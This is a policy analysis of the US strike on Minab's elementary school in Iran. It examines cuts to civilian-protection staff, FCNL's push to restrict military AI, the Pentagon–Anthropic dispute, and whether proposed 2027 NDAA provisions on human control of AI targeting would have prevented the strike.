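CNN's report about the ignored warnings, if true, would help the mission's case by showing that somebody knew the data were unreliable. But one analyst apparently knew in 2019 that the site looked like a school, someone else knew years later that the record was old, and the commander who approved the strike may have known neither. It is reasonable to say that the United States as a whole had been warned, but a criminal court would have to convict an individual, and would consider what that person knew.

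Lawyers who have no sympathy for the strike have criticized the mission's reasoning. Two days after the mission published its report, *The Iran IIFFM's Unconvincing War Crimes Analysis* (Opinio Juris, 2026) rejected its war-crimes analysis. In *Parsing the UN Fact-Finding Mission's Report on U.S. Strikes in Iran*, Rona (2026) thought the mission could have said more to make a convincing case.

The mission's choice of crime needs more explanation. In a statement quoted in Naharnet's *UN-backed experts cite possible US war crimes in Iran strikes* (2026), it accuses the United States of "launching indiscriminate attacks". Lawyers usually apply that term to attacks that are not aimed at a specific military target, such as shelling a whole town, but the mission found that the missiles were aimed at one building and hit it. An attack directed at a civilian object looks like a better description,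 but many lawyers think that crime requires knowledge that the object is civilian. The UN tribunal for the former Yugoslavia accepted recklessness as enough in a case about the siege of Sarajevo. The International Criminal Court's general rule is stricter and requires intent and knowledge, and the United States does not belong to that court anyway.

"Reasonable grounds to believe" is also a lower standard than a criminal conviction requires, and the mission cannot prosecute anyone. *The U.S. Strike on Minab's Shajareh Tayyebeh Elementary School* (Amann and Dannenbaum, 2026) examines whether the strike violated the laws of war, and their second article, published the next day, turns to American accountability. For Minab, the first question is easier to answer, because the school had been visible in satellite images for about nine years and checking it would have taken a few minutes.

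According to the reconstruction by Forensic Architecture and Sky News, the second wave hit the area at around 2:30 p.m., about 45 minutes after the first Iranian news reports of a strike on a girls' school. Forensic Architecture argues that US forces had a chance in between to reconsider what they had hit. Officers had reason to distrust Iranian media in the first hours of a war, and 45 minutes is not long to confirm a report from enemy territory, but they did not need to confirm it to postpone an attack on a fixed site. If staff could compile a target list in minutes, they could have removed a target before 2:30, provided that someone was following the news and had the authority to act on it.

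## Did cuts to civilian-protection staff contribute?

Until 2025 CENTCOM had a team of about ten people whose work included finding out where schools were. That team is now reportedly down to one person. Both March letters criticized the cuts to such staff and asked about AI. The database's listing of the school as a military site was already years out of date when Hegseth took office, so the cuts can't explain the error, though they may help to explain why nobody caught it.

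### What the staff do before a strike

The Pentagon adopted its CHMR action plan in August 2022, after the Kabul drone strike and a New York Times investigation into deaths from American air strikes. According to ProPublica, the plan was meant to put civilian-protection specialists on the teams that choose targets. Congress also required the Pentagon to run a Civilian Protection Center of Excellence (the Center), which trains and supports commands such as CENTCOM.

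In March, the House members asked about civilian environment teams, which map schools, hospitals and homes and learn when people gather in them. Red teams question the evidence that a building is still, for example, a barracks. The Department of War's *Annual Report on the Civilian Protection Center of Excellence* (2026) describes how CENTCOM brought analysts of both kinds into targeting for Operation Poseidon Archer, the strikes on Yemen's Houthis that began in January 2024.

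Cutting CHMR staff did not abolish the older duties to keep a no-strike list and estimate collateral damage, which the Joint Chiefs' 2015 instruction already required. But the list depends on accurate and complete information, and finding unlisted schools is the sort of work the CHMR specialists do.

### How deep the cuts went

In their October letter, House members wrote that CENTCOM's CHMR staff had fallen from over ten to one and the Center's from over thirty to seven. Other sources give broadly similar figures. The Intercept's *Hegseth’s War Department Slashed Civilian Protection Staff, Brought in AI Assessments* (2026) also reports that CENTCOM's staff fell from ten to one, and attributes the figure to Admiral Cooper.

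The Center had about 40 people, including contractors, in January 2025 and nine at the end of that September, according to the Pentagon's annual report. The nine were seven civilians and two service members, so the House members' "seven" probably counts only civilians. The report puts the cut at about two thirds, but a drop from 40 to nine is more than three quarters. Two defense officials told The Intercept that staffing was still at the September 2025 level in July 2026, months into the war.

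The cuts are also often put at 90 percent. Senator Gillibrand used that figure when she questioned Hegseth in April, and ProPublica's sources used it for the whole program. In a letter that month, posted by the Office of Senator Warren (2026), senators said the cuts at the combatant commands exceeded 90 percent. The 90 percent figure fits CENTCOM but is too high for the Center.

The cuts came well before the strike. The Intercept (2025) reported in April 2025 that the Pentagon was eliminating or shrinking these offices. The reductions were largely complete by the end of September, five months before the war.

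### What the inspector general found

The Pentagon's inspector general published an evaluation of the program on 13 May 2026. Critics have taken it to show that the military can no longer meet two duties that Congress wrote into law. The Department of Defense Inspector General (2026) is a little more careful, finding that the Pentagon "may not comply" with its own required policy and lacks some of the people and tools it needs. The two statutes are:

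- **Section 936 of the NDAA for fiscal year 2019**, now a note to 10 U.S.C. § 134. A senior civilian official must develop a policy on civilian casualties and oversee compliance with it.
- **10 U.S.C. § 184**, from the NDAA for fiscal year 2023. The defense secretary must operate the Center, which has nine purposes. A data platform would have served three of them, but the Army stopped paying for it.

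Elbridge Colby, the under secretary for policy, replied that the Pentagon complied with both laws because it had appointed the official and the Center still had full-time staff. The inspector general disagreed because the laws also require the official to oversee the policy and the Center to be able to do its work. The inspector general seems right, since Colby's reply shows only that the official and the Center exist. But the inspector general cites no minimum staff level in either law, so the cuts are not automatically illegal.

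The Pentagon seems to have understood that the law was an obstacle, and in May 2025 it asked Congress to repeal the requirement for the Center. By April 2026 Hegseth had not announced a decision on the program's future, but it had already lost most of its staff and funding.

Adam Smith was blunter than the inspector general, telling Army Secretary Dan Driscoll at a hearing covered by Army Times (2026), "You are in violation of the law right now on civilian harm." The Intercept (2026) reported that the Center's former chief of harm assessments called the evaluation a "whitewash".

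The inspector general's staff did the evaluation between October 2024 and September 2025, before the war, so it does not address the Minab strike. They also found many problems with the program that predated the cuts. Hiring was slow, the steering committee did not settle which offices were responsible for which tasks until December 2024, and people who tested the data platform found it unusable.

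One of the older gaps directly affects targeting. The Joint Staff, which supports the Joint Chiefs, had not set a common standard for how certain intelligence must be before a commander treats a target as positively identified. It replied that setting one had never been part of the action plan.

The evaluation does show that Pentagon officials knew the risk. Officials at the Joint Staff and the commands said that eliminating the staff and funding would raise the chance of civilian casualties and failed strikes. In comments sent in January 2026, less than two months before the school strike, the Joint Staff asked the inspector general to attribute this warning to it instead of to the commands.

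### The dismissal of the military lawyers

In February 2025 Hegseth removed senior judge advocates general, the officers who head the legal corps of the armed services. Human Rights Watch (2026) says he replaced those of the Army, Navy and Air Force, while The Intercept's *Hegseth Brags of a Deadlier War Machine* (2026) says he fired only those of the Army and Air Force. The Navy's top lawyer had recently retired, which probably explains the difference. Hegseth said he removed them because he did not want "roadblocks" to the president's orders.

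Losing the heads of the legal corps removed no direct check on the Minab target, because they do not normally review individual strikes. Lawyers on the commander's own staff do that. A lawyer who saw a file that described the target as a naval base would also have had little reason to object.

The indirect effect on military lawyers could matter more. At a Senate hearing in March, Elizabeth Warren argued that they can't give their best advice if they fear losing their jobs for raising concerns. That is plausible, since asking for a new image of an old target means asking people in a hurry to wait. But there is no published account of a lawyer having doubts about this target and keeping quiet.

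### "No stupid rules of engagement"

On 2 March, two days after the strike, Hegseth said the United States was fighting with "no stupid rules of engagement" and "no politically correct wars", according to the Washington Examiner's *‘No stupid rules of engagement’ for US* (2026). Rules of engagement are orders on when, where, how and against whom the military may use force. On 4 March he called the new rules "bold, precise and designed to unleash American power, not shackle it".

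He had explained what he meant by "stupid" the previous fall, in a speech to hundreds of senior officers at Quantico, Virginia, where he called the rules "politically correct and overbearing" and said he wanted common sense instead. The idea comes from his time as an infantry officer. In his 2024 memoir, he argued that strict limits on when his platoon could open fire had put his soldiers in greater danger, according to a New York Times report carried by TribLive. When Senator Mark Kelly pressed him in April on a different remark, a promise of "no quarter", he answered, "We fight to win, and we follow the law" (Phoenix New Times).

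By his own account, then, he opposed restrictions that go beyond the law, like those commanders adopted in Iraq and Afghanistan to keep the population on their side. A defense secretary may drop those restrictions. The Pentagon's law-of-war manual leaves stricter standards to policymakers, but it says that forces must take feasible precautions to verify that a target is military. Checking whether a building is a school is part of that legal minimum. Warren asked General Francis Donovan whether telling a base from an elementary school was a stupid rule of engagement, and he answered "No, Senator," according to the transcript posted by the Office of Senator Warren (2026).

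The 2 March remark came after the 28 February strike, so it could not have caused it. The Quantico speech could have had some influence if planners took it to mean that speed mattered more than care. The Pentagon has not published the rules in force that morning, so it is unclear whether they required a recent image of a fixed target. Hegseth's tone changed as the evidence about the school came out. By 10 March he was saying that no nation takes more precautions to avoid targeting civilians.

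### Do these procedures suit a large war?

David Deptula, a retired Air Force general who led air operations early in the Afghanistan war, shares Hegseth's view that protections for civilians had become too burdensome. He made the case before the Iran war in Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Can AI Help Targeteers Curb Civilian Casualties?*. He said planners told him in 2015 that approving a target in Syria could take more than 45 days. He also recalled that restrictive rules had once made the United States pass up a chance to kill the Taliban leader Mullah Omar, and he asked how many people had died as a result.

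Deptula argues that procedures for a handful of strikes a day won't work in a war with China, where there might be thousands or tens of thousands of targets daily. Many of those targets would also be bunkers and command posts far from civilians. Looser rules bring a military benefit. General Alex Grynkewich, then the Joint Staff's director of operations, said that delegating authority to commanders had allowed a faster pace of strikes in Yemen in 2025.

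The Center had partly accepted this. It ran a war game on protecting civilians in a large Pacific war and commissioned a study which found that such a war may require estimating harm across a whole area instead of investigating every incident.

The Iran campaign had more than 1,000 targets on the first day, which made it closer to the large war Deptula describes than to Afghanistan. But his argument is about pace, which matters much less for a fixed site such as the school. The site was also not a bunker far from civilians.

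Better software is more promising. Palantir has a tool that searches a set distance around a proposed target for schools, hospitals and homes. It always uses the no-strike list, and the military chooses which other data to add. That list can be out of date, which is one reason Palantir wants to add sources such as phone locations and recent photographs. Deptula likes such tools, despite his doubts about the rules.

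The search can still find only what is in its data, so it would have missed the Minab school if nobody had recorded it. It needs a current map of civilian sites, which the Center was working to supply. The Center had developed a layer for Maven that shows the civilian environment, and an AI assistant it was piloting cut the time needed to validate such information by 97 percent in an Army exercise. The Center lost most of its staff that same year. No public account shows whether CENTCOM was using the civilian layer when it planned the strikes on Iran.

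### Could the missing staff have caught the school?

The best chance of catching the error was probably a map of schools, because analysts can draw one without relying on the target record. An analyst listing the schools in Minab could have found this one through its website. Comparing the map with the target list would have shown the same building marked as both a school and part of a base, even if nobody had suspected the old entry.

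A red team would first have had to pick the school out of a long list. Asking when anyone had last looked at the building, and what they saw, might then have been enough. An estimate of civilian harm would probably not have helped, since it would have relied on the old entry.

Ten people could plausibly have done this work. If it takes 20 minutes to compare a target with a map and a recent image, 1,000 targets take about 333 hours. That is less than a working week for a team of ten and more than eight weeks for one person. This estimate overstates what the old team could have done, because not all ten were analysts, and planners reportedly added hundreds of targets late. But the team could have checked the sites closest to homes first.

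On the other hand, the program had existed since 2022, and the wrong entry went uncorrected even in its best years. Only three of the ten combatant commands could show the inspector general that they had even partly covered the civilian environment in their plans. The Pentagon had also made the Defense Intelligence Agency, whose records were wrong, responsible for producing civilian-environment analysis. Analysts who drew on the same records could have repeated the mistake.

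Current and former CHMR staff told ProPublica that it is impossible to know whether a stronger team would have prevented the civilian deaths in Iran, though they think it could have made a difference. Their admission of uncertainty carries some weight because they have reason to defend their program. Bloomberg's sources on the Pentagon's unreleased review, however, counted the staff cuts among the failures behind the strike. When Representative Jill Tokuda of Hawaii linked the cuts to the strike in April, Hegseth told her she was "insinuating something where an investigation is not complete".

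The cuts probably made such a mistake more likely, but nobody has shown that they were decisive in this case. Their effect on what happened afterwards is clearer. Cooper said in May that the military had no way to corroborate reports of strikes on schools and hospitals, and that he knew of one active civilian-casualty investigation after the use of 13,629 munitions. According to officials who spoke to The Intercept, the nine people left at the Center may not investigate Minab.

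## What does the Friends Committee on National Legislation want?

The Friends Committee on National Legislation (FCNL), a nonpartisan Quaker lobby in Washington, wants Congress to restrict the military's use of AI, whereas most of the pressure over Minab has come from lawmakers who want an explanation. FCNL lobbyist Allen Hester described this effort in FCNL's *Challenging the Pentagon's Push for Weaponized AI* on 10 November 2026 and cited the school strike as one reason for it.

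Quakers founded FCNL in 1943. Their tradition rejects war, so FCNL's objections to the Pentagon go well beyond AI. FCNL also wants to end the Iran war, eliminate nuclear weapons and abolish draft registration. Hester works on nuclear disarmament and Pentagon spending at FCNL. In January, Hester (2026) praised Congress for repealing outdated war authorizations but objected to the automatic registration of young men for the draft, a change in the same year's defense policy bill.

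### What the effort consists of

Hester writes that FCNL is giving more attention to the Pentagon's use of AI, "especially in the targeting and control of deadly weapons systems". It has joined the international coalition Stop Killer Robots and is lobbying Congress for regulations and guardrails.

Stop Killer Robots has more than 270 member organizations, according to *As Hegseth Touts Autonomous Warfare Command, Human Rights Expert Pushes Civilian Protections*. They want laws and norms that guarantee "meaningful human control" over the use of force. Article 36, a British campaign group, introduced that phrase in 2013. It was central to a week of talks in Geneva in 2016, where Human Rights Watch's *Killer Robots* urged governments to keep such control and ban fully autonomous weapons.

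No treaty defines "meaningful human control". Campaigners generally use the term to mean that a person knows enough about the target and its surroundings to judge the attack, has time to do so, can call it off and is answerable for the result.

The specific requests are in the recommendations FCNL gave Congress for the 2027 NDAA. It wants Congress to prohibit the use of AI in three areas:

- decisions to launch nuclear weapons
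- domestic surveillance
- the development or deployment of autonomous weapons

It also opposes further expansion of military AI without "clear legal limitations and robust congressional oversight". On 30 October, FCNL's *In its Final Days, this Congress Can Take Bold Steps for Peace* (2026) urged members to oppose NDAA provisions that would create or expand autonomous weapons systems.

So far AI is a fairly small part of FCNL's work. Days after Hester's statement, people at its annual meeting visited congressional offices and then settled the group's priorities for the next two years, according to FCNL's *This Week in the World* (2026). The preamble to FCNL's *Legislative Priorities for the 120th Congress* (2026) describes AI as relevant to everything the group does, but the priorities themselves, which seek limits on existing and new weapons, do not name AI. FCNL's *The “First 100 Days”*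 (2026), its foreign policy agenda for the new Congress, was published on 3 December and has five headings: the Iran war, arms for Israel, other arms deals, Pentagon spending and peacebuilding.

### From Minab to autonomous weapons

Hester's account of the strike has some mistakes. He gives the death toll as at least 168, although Iran's prosecutor had reduced it to 156 in April, and he calls the mixed school a girls' school. He is right that more than 160 members of Congress have demanded answers. FCNL can be careless with numbers elsewhere. In October it put the cost of the Iran war at more than $1 billion a day, but in December it cited a Congressional Budget Office estimate of $2 billion to $3 billion a month, no more than a tenth as much.

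He is more careful about AI, writing that overreliance on it "may be partly to blame" and linking to Bloomberg's September investigation. That fairly describes what Bloomberg's unnamed sources said, but the investigation is his only evidence that AI was involved in the strike.

FCNL's main remedy, a complete ban on autonomous weapons, would not have prevented the Minab strike, because by every published account people chose to attack the building.

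FCNL's focus on autonomous weapons is common. They are easier to picture than a targeting database, and Just Security observes that much of the public debate about military AI has concentrated on them.

Part of the argument still holds. If people using Maven failed to notice a school, removing those people is unlikely to help. A weapon that chose its own targets from the same records could have attacked the same building, with no one to reconsider the decision. This is a good reason to be wary of autonomous weapons even if AI turns out to have played no part at Minab, because bad records can mislead both people and machines.

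The demand for meaningful human control also makes sense if FCNL applies it to decision-support systems. Such control usually means that whoever approved the Minab strike needed reliable information about what the building was in 2026. FCNL evidently has such systems in mind, since Hester mentions targeting, and its call for legal limits on further expansion could cover Maven. But it does not specify those limits.

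FCNL's NDAA recommendations do not mention Minab, targeting databases or civilian-protection staff. A rule requiring someone to look at a recent image of a fixed site before attacking it and money to rehire CENTCOM's civilian-protection team would each have addressed the strike much more directly. FCNL could ask for both without giving up any of its other positions.

### The dispute with Anthropic

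Hester's next piece of evidence is the Pentagon's fight with Anthropic. The Pentagon wanted permission to use Claude for any lawful purpose, but the company would not allow its use for mass surveillance of Americans or in fully autonomous weapons. Anthropic rejected the Pentagon's terms on 26 February, two days before the Minab strike. It lost a $200 million contract and then faced a government blacklist and legal battles, according to Common Dreams.

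Hester writes that Anthropic opposed "the Pentagon's plan" to use AI for those two purposes. Representative Greg Casar of Texas similarly said in the Congressional Progressive Caucus's *Flashing Red Siren… Congress Must Act* that the administration wanted to let AI make life-and-death decisions without humans. Pentagon spokesman Sean Parnell denied this in February, saying the department had no interest in mass surveillance of Americans or in autonomous weapons that operate without human involvement.

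Hester's word "plan" is too strong, because the Pentagon could want permission to do something without planning to do it. Still, it is reasonable to ask why the Pentagon would give up a supplier over restrictions on things it did not intend to do. The Pentagon answers that a contractor should not set limits on lawful military operations. This argument has considerable merit, since voters cannot remove a company's executives and a commander cannot easily plan around terms of service that might change.

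However, "any lawful use" restrains the Pentagon only as much as the law does. Twenty faith leaders made this point in an April letter published by Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026), a nonprofit that campaigns on technology policy. They wrote that the United States has no laws restricting AI-enabled autonomous weapons without human oversight. They agreed with the Pentagon that a defense contractor should not settle the question, but they wanted Congress to settle it rather than a cabinet secretary alone. FCNL's case for legislation is most persuasive here, because anyone who accepts the Pentagon's objection to Anthropic's terms has a reason to want Congress to write some of its own.

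The dispute has little to do with Minab, though. Claude was used alongside Maven during the Iran campaign, and Anthropic's restrictions on domestic surveillance and fully autonomous weapons did not prevent that, because they do not cover helping an officer find points of interest. Anthropic and FCNL also hold different positions on fully autonomous weapons. FCNL wants Congress to prohibit them, whereas Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said in February that current models were not reliable enough for such weapons but that the weapons might one day prove critical to national defense.

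Hester also cites reporting that the Pentagon wanted AI that would "rarely say no" to military orders. Such AI could be dangerous if an order was plainly illegal. At Minab, the records reportedly described a military site, so they probably would not have led even a model that refused more often to refuse.

### The new command and the case for speed

Hester argues that neither the school strike nor the Anthropic dispute has slowed the Pentagon down. Hester's main example is the Autonomous Warfare Command, which Hegseth was promoting by April and the Pentagon created in September. Hester says the command is meant to build autonomous weapons and provide them across the military.

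The command is good evidence that the Pentagon wants more of these weapons, but much weaker evidence of how much control people will have over them, which depends on the rules the command works under. Some members of Congress favor a similar approach. The Senate Armed Services Committee's draft NDAA would allow a Robotic and Autonomous Systems Command, according to Common Dreams. Experts quoted there objected on practical grounds, expecting redundancy and waste. The Pentagon had itself considered cutting its combatant commands from 11 to eight.

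Hester adds that Hegseth's priority is speed, but the linked report dates from January, before the war, so it can't show how the Pentagon reacted to Minab. A presidential memorandum of 5 June, more than three months after the strike, would have been better evidence. In it, Small Wars Journal reports, Trump told the Pentagon to "eliminate unnecessary barriers to rapid deployment" of AI.

The administration has reasons for the hurry. Its AI Action Plan, quoted in the *AI Guardrails Act* (2026) from Senator Slotkin's office, calls for the armed forces to adopt AI aggressively. According to the Brennan Center, Hegseth has called the acquisition of new weapons technology "unacceptably slow". Palantir's chief technology officer, Shyam Sankar, goes further and says the West has "lost deterrence" against China because of too much regulation and bureaucracy. Palantir sells the software, so Sankar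 has a financial interest in this argument, but people without one also make it.

The argument against a congressional ban on autonomous weapons is roughly that if Chinese forces can find and attack targets faster than American forces, they may destroy American ships and bases while American commanders are still deciding. An enemy can also jam the link between a drone and its operator, so a drone that must wait for permission may be useless when it is most needed. The ban would also bind only the United States.

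Hester calls this competition a "dangerous arms race narrative". The description has some merit, since each country can use the other's haste to justify its own. But it doesn't address the point about jamming, or the possibility that China would go ahead anyway. Stop Killer Robots has a better reply in seeking an international treaty. That would need the agreement of the countries building these weapons, and inspectors would have trouble telling whether a drone needs an operator's approval, since a software update could quickly remove the requirement.

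None of this does much to excuse the Minab strike, because a country that needs very fast missile defenses can still have time to check a fixed site before attacking it.

### The human judgment the Pentagon already requires

The Pentagon does not appear to have replied to FCNL directly. It generally tells such critics that its policy already requires human judgment over the use of force. Directive 3000.09, revised in 2023, says autonomous weapons must allow commanders and operators to exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment". Hegseth told Senator Rounds in April that humans stay in the loop. Vice President JD Vance has also called for keeping life-and-death decisions in human hands, according to a June letter from Americans for Responsible Innovation to the armed services committees.

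FCNL and the administration are closer on the principle than Hester's talk of a "war on AI guardrails" suggests. They differ over who should write the rules and how strict they should be.

The directive is a safeguard, but a loose one. It does not require a person to approve each attack, and "appropriate" could mean close supervision of one weapon and very little of another. This flexibility is partly deliberate, because a ship's defenses may have seconds to stop a missile, while planners can spend days preparing an attack on a bridge. But the Pentagon decides what is appropriate and can change the directive without asking Congress. Trump's June memorandum ordered a new version within 90 days, so it was due in early September.

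Having a policy also does not guarantee that people follow it. In October, a congressional watchdog reported that Pentagon AI projects do not always closely follow the department's own guidelines (Eisner, 2026, *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows*). The projects it surveyed included weapons with target recognition.

The directive's scope matters most for Minab. It governs autonomous weapons but not mission planning, so the Pentagon's usual reassurance has the same gap as FCNL's proposed ban. House lawmakers want to extend the directive to planning, which one analyst quoted in Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Congress Wants Controls on How AI is Used for Targeting and Planning* called a "big change".

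### The faith leaders' letter

The 20 faith leaders sent their letter to the chairs and senior Democrats of both armed services committees on 17 April, almost seven months before Hester's statement. FCNL is not among the signers, who include six rabbis, a Catholic monsignor, the two leaders of Mormon Women for Ethical Government and two people from the Buddhism & AI Initiative. The term "faith leaders" is slightly loose, since the list also has an engineering professor and a liaison from the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on the risks of AI.

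The signers mention "recent controversy" over the military's use of AI models, which Axios connected to the Anthropic dispute. They do not mention Minab, even though they wrote seven weeks after the strike and urged Congress not to "wait for a catastrophe". The omission was defensible because in April there was no good evidence that AI had contributed to the strike.

Their proposal fits the strike better than FCNL's does. They want a "human-in-the-loop" law that would require a person to examine the choice of any target AI has recommended, confirm that it complies with the rules of war and explicitly authorize it before the military strikes. The word "recommended" means the law would cover decision-support systems such as Maven.

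Such a law would probably have helped at Minab only if it had required the officer to look at a recent image as well as the existing record. The signers don't specify whether it should. Rocco's *Faith Leaders Urge Congress to Establish Guardrails on AI-Powered Autonomous Weapons* cites a poll in support of the letter, but the poll doesn't address this requirement either. In it, 75 percent of Americans agreed that decisions on lethal force should involve meaningful human judgment and not be left entirely to AI, which Hegseth could agree with too.

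The signers are also more accommodating to the military than FCNL is. They accept the use of technology in national defense and would allow exceptions for emergencies and for systems such as missile defense, where delay is dangerous. FCNL recommends prohibiting the development and deployment of autonomous weapons, with no such exceptions. Read literally, the recommendation could cover the automatic guns that American warships have carried since the 1980s to shoot down incoming missiles. FCNL may not intend that, but lawmakers would have to settle the question before turning the recommendation into law, and few are likely to vote to stop using those guns during a war with Iran.

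## Would the proposed laws prevent another Minab?

The proposed laws, as drafted, probably would not prevent another Minab. The military AI provisions before Congress mostly concern software and the person who approves an attack, but the reported mistake at Minab began in a database years before the strike. A few of the provisions could have given someone a better chance of catching it. As of 7 December, the final text of the 2027 NDAA had not come out, so it was unclear whether any of them would become law.

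### Where the NDAA stands

The House and Senate each write an NDAA, and negotiators then merge the two. The leaders of the House Armed Services Committee released their first drafts on 26 May, according to the Congressional Research Service's *FY2027 NDAA* (2026). The Senate committee sent its version to the full Senate on 15 June, but Democrats blocked it a month later because of the Iran war. BillTrack50 (2026), a legislative tracking site, lists the motion to take up the Senate bill as withdrawn on 23 July.

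The House passed its version on 22 July by 216 votes to 212. *House Passes $1.15 Trillion Defense Spending Bill* (Lee, 2026) reports that most Democrats voted no. Adam Smith argued that supporting anything in defense meant "de facto supporting this war". The Democrats who voted no were therefore also voting against AI rules that a fellow Democrat, Sara Jacobs, had championed. In mid-October, *Important Asia Provisions in the House and Senate 2027 National Defense Authorization* (Cooper and Burke, 2026) still compared the House's bill with the Senate committee's draft, which suggests that the full Senate had not passed its own.

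On 3 December the Senate majority leader, John Thune, took a procedural step toward combining the NDAA with a bill to fund the government past 11 December. *Lawmakers Eye Year-End Megabill to Avert Shutdown, Fund Military* (Rosenberg and Rainey, 2026) reported Thune as saying the NDAA was in good enough shape to pass if it were attached to another bill. Four days later, Political Wire's *Thune Eyes ‘Megadeal’ as Shutdown Looms* (2026) reported that senators might release the text that day. House Republican leaders preferred to pass the funding bill alone and perhaps take up the NDAA the following week. Until the text is released, outsiders can't tell which AI provisions the negotiators have kept. If Congress doesn't finish by 3 January, the bills expire and the new Democratic majorities start again.

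Senators were also negotiating over a Democratic proposal that could block money for offensive operations against Iran. If it passed, it would do more than any of the AI provisions to prevent another such strike in Iran, because it could stop the attacks in which US forces might hit the wrong building.

The administration's position on the AI provisions is less clear. The Office of Management and Budget's *Statement of Administration Policy* (2026), issued the day before the House vote, opens by thanking the committee and welcoming provisions that support what the administration has already done. President Trump's June memorandum, in which he told the Pentagon to remove barriers to rapid deployment, is probably a better guide to the White House's view of limits on AI.

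### What the Senate version requires

Five senators introduced military AI bills in May and June, and the Senate committee seems to have borrowed from most or all of those bills, according to Just Security's *Civilian Protection in the Age of Military AI* (2026). Most of the borrowed material is in section 1647, which draws on a bill by Chris Coons and Jack Reed. The section covers autonomous weapons and other military AI used in targeting, so it almost certainly covers Maven.

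Under section 1647, commanders and operators must be able to exercise "ultimate human responsibility" over the use of force. This means they can supervise, intervene in or stop the system's use of force, can ensure that it complies with the law, and understand the weapon's "operational context". Senator Mark Kelly of Arizona had proposed much the same in his own bill. *Sen. Kelly amendment in defense bill would ensure ‘ultimate human responsibility’* (O'Shaughnessy and Oyer, 2026) credits him with adding a provision on human authority over lethal force to the NDAA.

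The Pentagon would also have to sort its systems into two tiers by risk, including the risk of harm to civilians, and decide how much human judgment each tier needs. It would review each system's design, review it again before use, and test it in realistic conditions to confirm that it works as intended and resists interference. It would record failures in an incident repository so that engineers and commanders could learn from them. The Senate bill would also require training for operators and for anyone who may need to question or override an AI system's output or switch the system off.

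The reviews come late for Maven, which the military has used in targeting since at least 2019, when it helped in the operation that killed Islamic State leader Abu Bakr al-Baghdadi. A review of its design would now be useful only if the Pentagon were willing to change software that its commands already depend on.

Section 1653 would require the defense secretary to issue regulations that keep the use of force under a clear and accountable human chain of command. A person would remain responsible for using a weapon, whether it was autonomous or only AI-enabled.

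The Senate bill also prohibits three uses of AI:

- launching or detonating nuclear weapons
- certain kinds of surveillance inside the United States
- lethal force by autonomous weapons without appropriate human judgment

These come from the AI Guardrails Act, a short bill by Senator Elissa Slotkin of Michigan that contains little else. Her bill would let the defense secretary waive the prohibition on autonomous weapons in "extraordinary circumstances", if the weapon made no more errors than a person doing similar work. The Senate NDAA is stricter because it has no waiver. It still falls short of what FCNL asked for, since autonomous weapons would remain legal as long as people exercised appropriate judgment over them.

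None of the three prohibitions would have applied to the Minab strike, because people chose the target. The bipartisan Human Authority over Autonomous Weapons Act would not have applied either if it covers only autonomous weapons.

### What the House version requires

The House bill is less strict than the Senate's, but its Section 1524 is more relevant to the Minab strike than any provision in the Senate bill. The section, which Jacobs championed, would require the Pentagon to revise Directive 3000.09, its policy on autonomous weapons.

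Section 1524 would extend the 2012 directive to AI meant to "support, recommend, or materially influence" decisions about using force. A House subcommittee's description, quoted in Air & Space Forces Magazine, includes operational planning, target development, weaponeering (matching a weapon to a target) and recommendations to attack. Maven helps with most of these tasks.

The revised directive would have to cover human responsibility, human intervention, testing, training, risk reduction, and records for tracing and auditing what a system did. It would also have to sort systems into categories with different limits. But the House leaves the content of those rules to the Pentagon. The Pentagon could write a useful rule, such as requiring Maven to display the date a person last looked at each site. It could also merely repeat that commanders must exercise appropriate judgment, and still tell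 Congress it had complied.

The timing is also awkward, because section 1524 might have the Pentagon revise a policy it had just rewritten under Trump's June memorandum. A second revision could be useful if the rewritten policy is weaker than the 2023 version, since the Pentagon would have to cover the subjects on Congress's list whatever the president preferred.

Section 1502, also from Jacobs, would set up a program for reporting incidents and vulnerabilities in the Pentagon's AI systems. Because the program would cover vulnerabilities, people could report a weakness before it hurt anyone. Section 1089 of the House bill also calls for doctrine on unmanned autonomous systems, but its only safeguard is a general instruction to comply with safety and legal requirements.

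### Testing the provisions against the reported failures

Unnamed officials have described four failures before the strike. An analyst's note sat in a tool with no connection to the targeting database, reviewers left the old entry unchanged, users bypassed a warning about old intelligence, and planners added targets in a hurry. If those accounts are right, this is roughly how much each provision might have helped, had it been in force by 2025:

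| Provision | Unconnected databases | Unchanged entry | Bypassed warning | Hurried list |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Senate 1647 (responsibility, testing, incidents) | Only if testers used outdated records | Only if testers used outdated records | Perhaps, if staff had reported earlier cases | Perhaps, if the Pentagon chose a strict tier |
| Senate 1653 (chain of command) | No | No | A little, as a deterrent | A little, as a deterrent |
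| Senate prohibitions | No | No | No | No |
| House 1502 (incident reporting) | Perhaps, if someone reported the gap | Unlikely | Perhaps, if someone reported the habit | No |
| House 1524 (revised directive) | Depends on the Pentagon's rules | Depends on the Pentagon's rules | Depends on the Pentagon's rules | Depends on the Pentagon's rules |

The unconnected databases are the hardest failure for an AI law to address, because AI was not necessarily involved. An analyst noticed a school but recorded it in a database that was not connected to the target records. None of the provisions would require the Pentagon to connect its analysts' notes to those records, which might have prevented the strike.

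Testing could have exposed the problem indirectly. If testers had added a school with an old military label to Maven's data, they would have learned that the software passed it along. But the standard in section 1647 is whether a system works as intended, and Palantir says identifying bad intelligence was not its responsibility. By that standard, Maven could recommend a school and still pass. A separate bill by Senator Adam Schiff of California is better on this point because it requires tests with a realistic civilian presence, but testers would still have to think of including outdated records.

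The same applies to the unchanged entry. An AI law might require Maven to show the age of a record, but the Defense Intelligence Agency maintains the record, and reviewers reportedly confirmed it several times. A record confirmed last year looks recent even if nobody has looked at the building since 2015. Showing the date of the latest image someone examined would be more useful, but the bills don't require that.

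The proposals might have done the most good by changing how users responded to the warning they bypassed. The Senate's training requirement covers questioning and overriding software, but according to CNN's sources, users at the Pentagon did override the software, and the software was right. Training that only taught people to be suspicious of AI could have made them quicker to dismiss the alert, so it also needs to teach them when to heed one.

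Senator Kirsten Gillibrand's bill would better address the reported mistake by sending uncertain or anomalous AI outputs to another person for review. If an alert about old intelligence counted as such an output, a user in a hurry could not have simply clicked past it. However, this requirement is not among the provisions that Just Security describes in the Senate NDAA. Kelly's bill would make the Pentagon keep records of targeting decisions, which might have made users more careful and would have helped investigators afterwards.

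Incident reporting might also have caught the habit. If staff routinely bypassed alerts before the war, someone could have reported it under section 1502, and a supervisor could have stopped it. But people rarely report a habit that everyone around them shares. Most of the Senate bills also define incidents as technical failures, which may not include an alert that appeared correctly but got no response. Few of the bills require reports of civilian harm or of people relying too much on the software.

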